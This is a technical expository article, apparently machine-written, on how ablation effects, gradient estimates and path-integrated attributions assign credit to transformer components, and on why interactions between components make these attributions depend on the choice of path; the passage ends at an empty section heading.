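# Path choice and interaction in attributing a network's output to ablated components

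## What is measured when network components are ablated?

Ablation is the removal of part of a system to find out what that part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use it on language models to help explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computation. They disable one part of a model, run the model again on the same text, and measure how much its performance on a task falls. If the parts work independently, this fall can be read as the part's contribution. If they interact, the effects of removing them one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together, and gradient methods divide the joint effect among the parts differently depending on the path between the ablated network and the intact one.

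### Components, replacements and output measures

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from a shared running vector, the residual stream, and add their outputs back into it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added.

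A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can remove separately. An attention head is an obvious example, because removing its term from the residual stream's sum leaves the other terms unchanged, at least until the next layer computes something from the altered total. An MLP, a single neuron or a piece of a weight matrix can also be a component. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, deletes one direction from a head's output matrix, which removes exactly one term from what the head adds to the stream. Using smaller components can require more computation because there are more of them to ablate. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the models they study, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. A circuit is a subset of components or connections that researchers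 claim carries out a behaviour.

Every ablation replaces a component's output with some other value, because later layers still need an input. Zero ablation puts in zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a dataset; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this average from 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. The other common method, usually called activation patching, puts in the value that the same component produced on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of storing a model's activations on "The Louvre is in", running it on "The Colosseum is in" with some of the stored activations inserted, and watching the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats activation patching as one kind of ablation, and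 this section follows that usage.

What an ablation measures depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero has no special meaning for most components, and a head that always adds roughly the same vector may matter only because later layers have come to depend on that constant. Zeroing it can give those layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports a practical consequence: under zero ablation, the final submodel needed more components to keep its performance. Replacing the output with its mean preserves the constant part, and using the value from a well-chosen second input preserves still more. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about who leads which country will reveal components that deal with the person but miss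 any that register only that the answer should be a country. The choice of replacement doesn't always change the results, though. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means and reached the same conclusions.

The experimenter must also choose which number to treat as the output. A language model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts these scores to probabilities. For the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a common output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this logit difference because it is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed vector adds a nearly fixed amount to the measure. They say that raising a logit by 2, by contrast, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.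 Two components that contribute independently to the logits will therefore seem to interact when the experimenter measures probabilities.

### A function of component strengths

All of these experiments fit one piece of notation. Give each component i a strength mᵢ, equal to 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is ablated. If aᵢ is the component's own output and bᵢ the replacement, the network receives

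mᵢaᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)bᵢ

in place of aᵢ. For a fixed input and a fixed set of replacements, the output measure is then a function f(m) of the strengths m = (m₁, …, mₙ). Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, attached variables of this kind to attention heads in order to decide which heads a model could lose.

The single effect of component i is the fall in f when mᵢ goes from 1 to 0 and every other strength stays at 1. The joint effect of a set of components is the fall in f when all their strengths go to 0 together; for the whole collection it is f(1, …, 1) − f(0, …, 0). Only the corners of the cube of strengths, where every strength is 0 or 1, correspond to ablations that anyone would run for their own sake. Intermediate strengths, such as a head at 0.4, are mathematically convenient, but the model was never trained with them.

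There is an ambiguity in aᵢ, harmless in a shallow network and important in a deep one. The experimenter can let the component compute its output afresh from whatever reaches it in the altered run, and scale the result. Or she can store its output from the intact run and overwrite the component with a scaled copy of the stored value, whatever has happened upstream. Take two components in sequence, with zero ablation. The first outputs 1, the second outputs a copy of what it receives from the first, and the output measure is the sum of the two outputs. Recomputing gives

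f(m) = m₁ + m₁m₂,

while overwriting with stored values gives

f(m) = m₁ + m₂.

Both functions equal 2 in the intact network and 0 when both components are ablated, so the joint effect is 2 either way. The single effect of the first component is 2 under recomputation, because the second component then has nothing to copy, but 1 if the second component keeps its stored output. The product m₁m₂ appears even though the network is entirely linear.

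Khemais proves more general statements of this sort. Overwriting one component and recomputing everything downstream gives the same values throughout the network as the matching edit to the component's weights, so a choice arises only when a second component is ablated. For an attention head and the MLP that follows it in the same layer, Khemais derives the gap between the fully recomputed result and an estimate that treats the two as independent. The gap is the change in the MLP's output caused by losing the head's contribution, counted only over the part of that output that the ablation does not remove. It is zero if the head stays intact or if the ablation removes the MLP's output completely, as in the two-component chain.

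Both functions are legitimate. With stored values, f measures what a component adds directly, and with recomputed values it also includes what the component causes later components to add. But a stored value already depends on everything upstream, so it doesn't isolate one component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that inserting a late component's clean activation can restore a behaviour while an important earlier component remains corrupted. If an attribution doesn't specify how it treats later components, it is unclear which f it describes.

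### The gradient estimate and where it fails

Ablating components one at a time takes a run of the model for each, which is tolerable for a few hundred heads and very expensive for 350,000 neurons. The gradient offers a shortcut. Raising mᵢ slightly moves the component's output in the direction aᵢ − bᵢ, so the chain rule gives

∂f/∂mᵢ = (gradient of f with respect to the component's output) · (aᵢ − bᵢ).

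For zero ablation, bᵢ is 0 and the derivative is gradient times activation, which *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses to score heads for removal. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivatives for all components.

A first-order Taylor expansion around the intact network estimates the single effect of component i as ∂f/∂mᵢ, evaluated with all strengths at 1. It estimates the joint effect of a set of components as the sum of their derivatives, so it always omits interaction between them.

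Taylor expansions are reliable for small changes, but ablation makes a large one, taking the strength from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a one-variable network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, levelling off at x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a gradient-based attribution there gives x no credit, although x alone produced the whole change.

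The same thing happens with two components, and more interestingly. Suppose two heads in one layer supply 1 and 2 units of some signal, and a later stage passes on the total up to a ceiling of 1:

f(m₁, m₂) = min(1, m₁ + 2m₂).

Either head alone is enough to reach the ceiling. Neither takes input from the other, so recomputing their outputs gives the same result here as storing them. At the intact end, the total is 3, far above the ceiling, and the gradient is (0, 0). Just above the ablated end, the total is still below the ceiling and the gradient is (1, 2).

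| Ablated | f afterwards | Measured fall | Estimate from the intact end | Estimate from the ablated end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Component 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In this example, the gradient at the intact end gets both single effects right but misses the joint effect entirely. Expanding at the ablated end instead gives a joint effect of 3 when it is 1. Some practitioners do expand there. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes attribution patching, the usual gradient substitute for activation patching, as a linearisation around the corrupted activation.

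Ceilings of this kind also occur in real networks. An attention head distributes its attention by a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Once nearly all the weight rests on one token, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, while a large one may move the attention elsewhere. *AtP* (2024), a study of attribution patching in language models, identifies this saturation as one cause of false negatives, which are components that matter but receive a low score. Another cause it identifies is cancellation between positive and negative effects, which brings the estimate near zero for a component with substantial influence. Alongside its gradient score, *Entropy Meets Importance* gives an upper bound on the damage from masking heads. The bound consists of a first-order term and a quadratic remainder, and the paper treats the first-order term as dominant. That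 may be reasonable for many heads, but it is not guaranteed. For the pair under the ceiling, the first-order term is zero and the remainder accounts for the entire effect.

### Integrating along a path

If a gradient at one point misleads, one can collect gradients all the way from the ablated network to the intact one. Choose a path γ(t) through the cube of strengths that begins with every component ablated at t = 0, ends with every component intact at t = 1, and never lowers a strength on the way. The path attribution of component i is

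Cᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂mᵢ at γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

The formula multiplies the sensitivity of f to component i at each moment by the rate at which component i is being restored, and adds up the products. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote it for a network's input features, such as pixels, with a baseline input instead of an ablated network. The mathematics is the same when component strengths replace features. When all strengths rise together, γ(t) = (t, …, t), the method is integrated gradients.

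Path attributions have a property called completeness: the credits of all components sum to the joint effect. The proof is the chain rule followed by the fundamental theorem of calculus,

Σᵢ Cᵢ = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (∂f/∂mᵢ) γᵢ′(t) dt = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) f(γ(t)) dt = f(1, …, 1) − f(0, …, 0).

Kinks such as the one at the ceiling cause no problems as long as f is continuous and the path meets them only at isolated points.

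On the straight path the running example becomes min(1, 3t). The gradient is (1, 2) until t reaches 1/3 and (0, 0) after that, so component 1 receives a credit of 1/3 and component 2 receives 2/3, which add up to the correct total of 1. The flat stretch that made the estimate at the intact end wrong contributes nothing here. In a real network, one approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, far fewer than one run per neuron.

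The integral exactly recovers the difference in output between the two ends of the path, which the experimenter chooses. If the path starts with only component 2 ablated and restores it while component 1 stays intact, component 2 receives a credit of 0, which is its single effect. If the path starts with both components ablated, their credits sum to the joint effect, which is 1. Completeness constrains only this sum, so another path between the same two ends may divide it differently. A component's credit also does not predict the result of ablating it. On the straight path, component 2 receives two thirds of the output, but removing it from the intact network does not change the output.

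## Why do single-component ablation effects not add up to the joint effect?

Each of the two components under the ceiling has a single effect of 0, yet their joint effect is 1. These results are consistent because a single effect measures what one component contributes while the other still works, and in the joint ablation neither works. The difference between these conditions can be written exactly, first for two components and then for any number.

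### Two components

Write s₁ = f(1,1) − f(0,1) and s₂ = f(1,1) − f(1,0) for the single effects, and J = f(1,1) − f(0,0) for the joint effect. Subtraction gives

J − s₁ − s₂ = −[f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)].

The quantity on the left is the interaction, which equals minus the second difference of f, the bracket on the right. The second difference measures how much more restoring component 1 raises f when component 2 is intact than when component 2 is ablated.

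Removing component 1 first lowers the output by s₁, and then removing component 2 lowers it by f(0,1) − f(0,0). These two reductions always add up to J. The single-component effects do not, because component 2's effect is measured with component 1 still present. The interaction is therefore the change in component 2's effect caused by ablating component 1, and swapping the two components gives the same value. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) interpret pairs of attention heads in this way.

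Logic gates give the simplest cases.

| Case | f(m₁, m₂) | Single effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | m₁ + m₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | m₁m₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Running example | min(1, m₁ + 2m₂) | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the AND case, removing either component destroys the whole output, so the single effects sum to twice the joint effect. The single effects also sum to more than the joint effect in the two-component chain with recomputed outputs, f = m₁ + m₁m₂, where the interaction is 2 − (2 + 1) = −1. In the OR case, either component alone can produce the whole output, so the single effects sum to zero. The running example has the same value as OR at all four corners, so full ablations can't distinguish them, but the two differ at intermediate strengths. With component 1 ablated and component 2 at one half,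 OR gives 1/2 and the running example gives 1.

The term "adder" comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), who use the three gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to show what circuit searches miss. A search that ablates components in the intact network can recover every member of an AND or an adder, but not every member of an OR. Gradient scores computed on the intact network find no member of an OR, just as the gradient of the running example was (0, 0) at the intact end. A greedy search keeps one member of an OR, because that member becomes essential once the search has discarded the other and left it out.

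Throughout, a positive interaction means that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects, as in OR, and a negative one means that it falls short, as in AND. The second difference has the opposite sign, which is an easy source of confusion. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use both quantities: their interaction among several ablated components is the joint effect minus the single effects, while their interaction between one component and the rest of the model is a second difference. Redundancy makes the one positive and the other negative. The reversal has a simple cause. If aᵢ = 1 − mᵢ is the amount of ablation, the output lost from an AND is

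1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂,

which is an OR of the ablations, and the output lost from an OR is a₁a₂. A function that needs both parts fails when either fails.

Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice shows that, for a smooth f, the second difference also equals the average of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂m₁∂m₂ over the unit square. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a component and the part of the residual stream that bypasses it. They bound the size of the interaction by the product of how far the component's output moves, how far the rest of the stream moves, and the greatest curvature of the output measure in between. The interaction is therefore very small when both changes are small.

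However, curvature can be hard to find. The running example is flat or linear everywhere except along the crease m₁ + 2m₂ = 1, and the whole interaction comes from crossing that crease. All its derivatives are zero at the intact network, so a Taylor expansion there misses the interaction no matter how many terms it has.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network with a backup component that supplies a signal only when a primary set of components is missing, which is an OR, and another component that nothing downstream reads. In the intact network, the backup and the unread component have the same activation, a derivative of zero and no effect when ablated alone. The paper thus proves that no score computed from those three quantities can tell the two apart, although the backup carries the whole signal once the primary set is gone. Measuring the gap between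 the joint effect and the sum of the single effects therefore requires ablating components together.

### Any number of components

With three components, subtracting the single effects and the three pair interactions from the joint effect may still leave a remainder, which is the three-way interaction. The Möbius transform extends this procedure to sets of any size.

Let D(A) be the joint effect of ablating the set A, with D(∅) = 0. For every non-empty set T, define

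I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) D(A), summed over all subsets A of T.

For one component this is the single effect, and for two it is the joint effect minus the two single effects. For three it is

I(1,2,3) = D(1,2,3) − D(1,2) − D(1,3) − D(2,3) + D(1) + D(2) + D(3).

The transform inverts exactly:

D(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S.

When we substitute the definition of I(T) into this sum, each D(A) appears once for every T between A and S, with alternating signs. If S has k more members than A, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is 0 unless k = 0, so only D(S) remains. The result is exact, and f need not be smooth.

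A set of n components has one term for each of its 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Of these terms, n are single effects, n(n − 1)/2 are pair interactions, and the rest involve three or more components. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pair interactions and about 2 × 10⁴³ terms in all.

Interactions among three or more components can also matter. Suppose that any one of three components is enough to produce an output of 1. Ablating any one or two of them has no effect, so testing every pair would reveal nothing. The joint effect of 1 comes entirely from the three-way term. Now suppose that the output is 1 only when all ten components are intact (an AND). Each single effect is 1 and the joint effect is also 1, so the interactions must total −9. These terms alternate in sign, with the 45 pairs contributing −45, the 120 triples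 +120, the 210 sets of four −210, and so on. Stopping at pairs would give a joint effect of 10 − 45 = −35, which is further from the true value of 1 than the sum of the single effects, 10.

The number of non-zero terms also depends on whether one starts from the intact network or the fully ablated one. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) applies the transform to the variables that are switched on, starting from none. For two variables with outputs α (neither), β and γ (one each) and δ (both), the pair term is δ − β − γ + α, which is the second difference. An AND of ten components has a single non-zero term, m₁m₂⋯m₁₀, when one starts from the fully ablated network, but all 1,023 terms are non-zero when one starts from the intact network, as ablation effects do. An OR of ten components has 1,023 non-zero terms from the fully ablated network and one from the intact network.

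This matters because algorithms for estimating the transform rely on most terms being zero. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) calls a function s-sparse if at most s of its terms are non-zero, and defines its degree as d if none of those terms involves more than d variables. *Learning to Understand* (2024) gives an algorithm that, under certain assumptions, recovers K non-zero terms among n variables from a number of evaluations proportional to Kn. This is far fewer than 2ⁿ if the function is sparse from the chosen starting point.

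Experimenters can measure one useful sum of interaction terms without such an assumption. Gong and colleagues show that ablating a set S changes the effect of any other component by exactly the sum of all terms that contain that component and at least one member of S. Experimenters can find this sum by comparing the component's effect when S is intact with its effect when S is ablated. The individual terms, which may reinforce or cancel one another, remain unknown.

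### The quadratic case and the Optimal Brain methods

If the output measure is a loss, which rises as performance worsens, its rise takes the place of the fall in f. Suppose that this rise is quadratic in the ablation amounts a = (a₁, …, aₙ):

loss change = g·a + ½ aᵀHa.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss in aᵢ at the intact network, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Ablating component i alone sets aᵢ to 1 and leaves the other amounts at 0, so the single effect is

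gᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢ.

Ablating everything gives

Σᵢ (gᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Hᵢⱼ.

The cross terms have no factor of ½ because Hᵢⱼ and Hⱼᵢ are equal and both appear in the product. Each Hᵢⱼ is the interaction of one pair, and all terms for three or more components are zero. A gradient estimate leaves out ½Hᵢᵢ, so it gets even the single-component effects wrong. Ablating each component separately corrects that error but still leaves out Hᵢⱼ.

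Researchers encountered these cross terms long before anyone ablated attention heads, when they tried to shrink networks by deleting weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla looked for the weights whose deletion would raise the training error least. Their digit-recognition network had 2,578 free parameters, and its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, too many to compute conveniently at the time. They treated the error as quadratic, assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the slopes vanish, and took the effect of deleting several weights to be the sum of their individual effects. This last approximation discards every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian and gives each weight uₖ a score of ½hₖₖuₖ², where hₖₖ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight.

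Le Cun and colleagues compared the summed scores with the error they measured after deletion. The two agreed well up to about 800 deleted parameters, roughly 30 per cent of the network, and then diverged. The researchers attributed the divergence to off-diagonal terms, which grow disproportionately as more parameters are deleted, and to terms beyond the quadratic, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

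Three years later, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the whole Hessian. The method deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to minimise the increase in error. In the quadratic approximation, deleting weight w_q then increases the error by w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq), where H is now the Hessian for the weights themselves and [H⁻¹]_qq is a diagonal entry of its inverse. Hassibi and Stork reported that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they had examined, with many off-diagonal entries comparable to the diagonal ones. They trained a nine-weight network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and compared three ways of choosing a weight to delete. Picking the smallest weight, using Optimal Brain Damage and using Optimal Brain Surgeon each gave a different choice. Only the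 network pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute XOR, and retraining did not fix the other two.

The same cross term can make deleting two weights together more harmful, but deleting one less harmful if the other is readjusted. Take two weights, both equal to 1, at a minimum of the error with H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 2 and H₁₂ = 1.8. Deleting one with the other fixed raises the error by 1. Deleting both raises it by 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases. But if one weight is deleted and the other can adjust, the remaining weight rises to 1.9 and compensates for most of the loss, so the error increases by only 0.19. Ablation studies leave the remaining weights fixed, so the relevant figures for them are 1 and 3.8. The Optimal Brain Surgeon score instead measures how well a network can do without a weight after the others adjust.

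Training may bring the slopes of the average training loss close to zero, but it does not do this for the logit difference on a particular family of prompts. A study of one task therefore has to keep the gᵢ in the formula. They contribute to the single effects but not to the interactions.

### Why small interactions accumulate

Suppose a network has 100 components. Ablating any one of them alone lowers the output measure by 0.01, and each pair has an interaction of 0.0002. Ablating any two together then lowers the measure by 0.0202, whereas their single effects add up to 0.0200. Most experimenters would attribute this 1 per cent discrepancy to noise and conclude that the components work independently.

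| Components | Sum of single effects | Number of pairs | Sum of pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 45 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4,950 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 499,500 | 99.9 |

For all 100 components, the single effects total 1.00 and the pair terms add 0.99. If there are no interactions among three or more components, the joint effect is 1.99, almost double the sum of the single effects. For n components, the ratio of the pair total to the single total is (n − 1)p/(2s), where s is the size of a single effect and p that of a pair term. This ratio grows with n even if p stays the same. The number of triples grows even faster than the number of pairs. A hundred components contain 161,700 triples, so three-way terms averaging only 0.000006 would add another 0.97.

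The last row of the table can't hold for most real output measures. A probability, for example, can't fall by more than 1. In a large network, the pair terms must therefore shrink or take both signs, or higher-order terms must offset them. This limits the joint effect, but the single effects still need not add up to it.

### When the terms cancel or vanish

If the 4,950 pair terms in the example had the same size but independent random signs, their total would typically be about 0.0002 × √4,950, or 0.014, and the single effects would predict the joint effect quite well. But there is little reason to expect random signs in a trained network. Interactions within a group of heads that duplicate one another tend to be all positive, while those within a group arranged in series tend to be negative. Both signs occur in practice. In *Accordion* (2026), removing groups of layers did between 0.15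 and 1.03 times the summed damage of the single removals, whereas *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a community of heads whose joint ablation did far more damage than ablating its heads separately.

Single effects can also add up to the joint effect even when every component interacts, because the interaction terms can cancel exactly. Chen and colleagues describe a toy circuit in which an AND of two components and an OR of two others feed an adder. Ablating all four components lowers the output from 2 to 0, and the single effects, 1, 1, 0 and 0, also total 2. The totals match because the AND pair has an interaction of −1 and the OR pair has one of +1. The circuit looks additive if only the totals are compared, but adding the single effects gives the wrong effect for ablating either pair: 2 instead of 1 for the AND, and 0 instead of 1 for the OR. Averaging over prompts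 can hide interactions in the same way if a pair behaves like an AND on some inputs and like an OR on others.

For single effects to add up correctly on every subset, every term with two or more components must be zero. This holds if f is additively separable, meaning that

f(m) = c + h₁(m₁) + … + hₙ(mₙ).

The functions hᵢ need not be linear. A component's effect can be strongly curved in its own strength without any interaction, because the curvature involves no other component. In a transformer, the condition holds if the components write to the residual stream, none of them reads what another has written, and the output measure is linear in the stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) starts from this case, in which ablation deletes terms from a sum, and shows that the condition fails for a head and the MLP that follows it. Stored outputs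 avoid that failure, but a normalisation step before the final logits can still couple the components, since it divides the stream by a quantity that depends on all of them.

Some artificial transformers are nearly separable. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, keeping each program variable in its own part of the residual stream and having each operation read only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models and found that in 99 of them the interaction between a component and the rest of the model was negligible on every input they tried. Good performance on these models therefore shows little about how well a method handles interaction.

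Components that add independently to the logits can interact with either sign when their effects are measured in probabilities. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit of a yes-or-no answer, and the intact model's logit is 4. Their effects on the logit are additive, but ablating one lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, while ablating both lowers it to 0.50. The interaction, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops, is +0.28. If another part of the model lowers the logit by 4 in every condition, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02, and the interaction is −0.28, even though the two components are the same. A positive interaction is therefore weak evidence of a backup mechanism until the experimenter has checked the scale. *Accordion* makes the related point that establishing compensation between layers requires measuring how later layers respond to the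 removal.

Even when the effects of ablating every combination of components add up, they don't determine the network's output at intermediate ablation strengths. Adding m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂) to any f changes no ablation effect, because the product is zero at every corner of the cube. But it does change the partial derivatives inside the cube, which path attributions integrate.

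## Why do different interpolation paths give a component different credit?

A path attribution integrates the output's partial derivative with respect to a component's strength as that strength rises from 0 to 1. If components interact, this derivative depends on the other components' strengths, so a component's credit depends on how far the others have risen while its own strength rises. By completeness, the credits sum to the same total on every path, so the choice of path can change only how that total is divided.

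For the AND function f = m₁m₂, the derivative with respect to m₁ is m₂. Restoring component 1 first gives it a credit of 0, because m₂ stays at 0 while m₁ rises, and gives component 2 a credit of 1. Restoring component 1 last reverses these credits. On the straight path, m₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1 along with m₁, so each component receives ½.

*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) generalizes the credits for the same product to arbitrary endpoints. On a path from (a, b) to (c, d), component 1 receives b(c − a) if it moves first, d(c − a) if it moves last, and the average of the two on the straight line. Its credit therefore differs by (c − a)(d − b) between the two orders. If both components end at full strength, starting them at half strength instead of fully ablated reduces this difference from 1 to ¼.

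### Restoring components one at a time

When a path restores components one at a time, each component receives the whole change in f that occurs while it moves. As Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) point out in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, such a path needs no integration. Each credit is the difference between two ablation runs. The component restored first receives whatever it adds to the fully ablated network, and the one restored last receives its single effect, since every other component is already intact.

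With two components, the credit for component 1 is f(1,0) − f(0,0) if it moves first and f(1,1) − f(0,1) if it moves last. The gap between these credits is the second difference, which is also the amount by which the combined effect of moving both components differs from the sum of their single effects.

The effect measured by activation patching can similarly depend on the order in which parts of the network are restored. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into an intact run, while denoising inserts an intact activation into a corrupted run. If the component is one variable and everything in the residual stream that bypasses it is another, noising measures the component's effect when it is restored last, and denoising measures its effect when it is restored first. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term.

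In the running example, min(1, m₁ + 2m₂), restoring either component alone raises the output to its ceiling of 1. The credits are therefore (1, 0) if component 1 is restored first and (0, 1) if component 2 is restored first. The component restored first gets all the credit, whereas in the AND the component restored last does.

### The area between two paths

Draw the strengths as a square, with m₁ running across and m₂ running up. Take two paths that never lower a strength, with heights u(m₁) and l(m₁), where u is never below l. Vertical stretches add nothing to component 1's credit because m₁ does not change there. The difference in its credit is therefore

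C₁(upper) − C₁(lower) = ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂m₁ at (m₁, u(m₁)) − ∂f/∂m₁ at (m₁, l(m₁))] dm₁.

For a smooth f, the bracket is the integral of the mixed derivative over the heights between the two paths, which gives

C₁(upper) − C₁(lower) = ∬ ∂²f/∂m₁∂m₂ dm₁dm₂,

taken over the region between them. This is a case of Green's theorem, which converts an integral around the edge of a flat region into an integral over its interior. Component 2's credit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the paths cross, the regions where they have swapped places count with the opposite sign. Ward and colleagues reach the same result in three dimensions with Stokes' theorem.

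For the AND, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference in a component's credit between two paths equals the area between them. The two one-at-a-time paths enclose the whole square, so their credits differ by 1. The straight path cuts the square in half and gives each component 1/2. The path m₂ = m₁², which keeps m₁ larger than m₂ between the endpoints, has an area of 1/3 beneath it and gives credits of (1/3, 2/3).

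*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that exact path integrals depend on the curve, not on the speed along it. Nonlinearly rescaling one component's strength, however, changes the curve. Suppose an experimenter describes component 2 by s, with m₂ = s². Raising m₁ and s together in a straight line then traces m₂ = m₁², and the credits for the AND become (1/3, 2/3) instead of (½, ½). The credits therefore depend on a convention about what counts as a half-ablated component. Ward and colleagues observe that nonlinearly rescaling one feature changes the credits under path methods in general, but not under one-at-a-time paths, which use only the corners.

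### When every path agrees

Let f be a function of n strengths with continuous second derivatives. Every component's credit is the same on all paths exactly when all the mixed derivatives ∂²f/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ with i ≠ j are zero throughout the cube. This is equivalent to

f(m) = c + h₁(m₁) + … + hₙ(mₙ).

Cheng uses differential forms to prove the result for any endpoints. A more elementary argument works for ablation, where the endpoints are fixed and no path lowers any component's strength.

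If f is a sum of functions hᵢ(mᵢ), one for each component, then ∂f/∂mᵢ is hᵢ′(mᵢ), which doesn't depend on any other component, so the credit of component i is hᵢ(1) − hᵢ(0) on every path.

For the converse, suppose that ∂²f/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ is non-zero somewhere. By continuity, it keeps one sign on some small square inside the cube, across which only mᵢ and mⱼ vary. Two paths can rise together from the ablated network to the lowest corner of this square, follow different edges to its highest corner, and continue together to the intact network. By the area formula, these paths give component i different credits. Path independence therefore requires every mixed derivative to be zero everywhere. Each ∂f/∂mᵢ then depends on mᵢ alone, and integrating these derivatives one component at a time recovers the sum.

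The result also holds for each component separately. In f = m₁ + m₂m₃, component 1 receives a credit of 1 on every path, while the split of the remaining 1 between components 2 and 3 depends on the path.

Cheng stresses that nonlinearity alone does not make credit depend on the path. In f = m₁¹⁰ + m₂, the derivative with respect to m₁ is 0 at the ablated end and 10 at the intact end, so a gradient taken at either end badly misestimates component 1's credit, which is exactly 1 on every path. The AND is linear in each strength when the other is fixed, but its credits depend on the path as much as they can without turning negative.

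Additive ablation effects don't guarantee path independence either. The function

f = m₁ + m₂ + 30m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)

has the same corner values as the adder, so both one-at-a-time paths give credits of (1, 1). The straight path does too, because of the symmetry between the components. But the path m₂ = m₁² gives (0, 2). The mixed derivative averages to zero over the whole square without being zero inside it.

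### Crossing a kink

The running example's mixed derivative is 0 everywhere except on the crease m₁ + 2m₂ = 1, where it does not exist. Integrating that zero would wrongly suggest that all paths agree. *The exterior derivative and the mean value equality in ℝⁿ* (2025) gives a version of Green's theorem for rectangles that does not require continuous derivatives, but the functions being integrated must still be continuous. It does not apply here because ∂f/∂m₁ jumps from 1 to 0 at the crease.

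The first formula of the derivation still holds, since it only compares ∂f/∂m₁ on the two paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines path methods under the condition that the partial derivative exists almost everywhere along the path, so crossing the crease once causes no problem. At a given m₁, the derivative is lower by 1 on the upper path if the crease lies between the paths, and otherwise it is the same on both. Component 1's credit is therefore lower on the upper path by the width, measured along the m₁ axis, of the part of the crease between the paths.

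Component 1's credit is the value of m₁ at which the path reaches the crease, which runs from (1, 0) to (0, ½). This value is 1 when component 1 is restored first, 1/3 on the straight path and 0 when it is restored last. The difference in credit between two paths equals the width of the crease between them, measured along m₁, with two thirds of the width below the straight path and one third above. By choosing the path, an experimenter can give component 1 any credit from 0 to 1.

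The second difference accounts for the kink without using derivatives. If we cut the square into small rectangles, the second differences of f on them add up to the second difference on the whole square, because the values at shared corners cancel. Any rectangle on which f is linear contributes 0, so the total of −1 comes only from rectangles that the crease crosses. For functions with kinks, the condition for path independence becomes that every rectangle in the square has a second difference of zero.

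A path that runs along a crease is a worse problem. For min(m₁, m₂), the whole straight path lies on the crease m₁ = m₂, where neither partial derivative exists, so the integral is undefined. Software still returns credits, but they depend on how it treats ties.

### How large the disagreement can be

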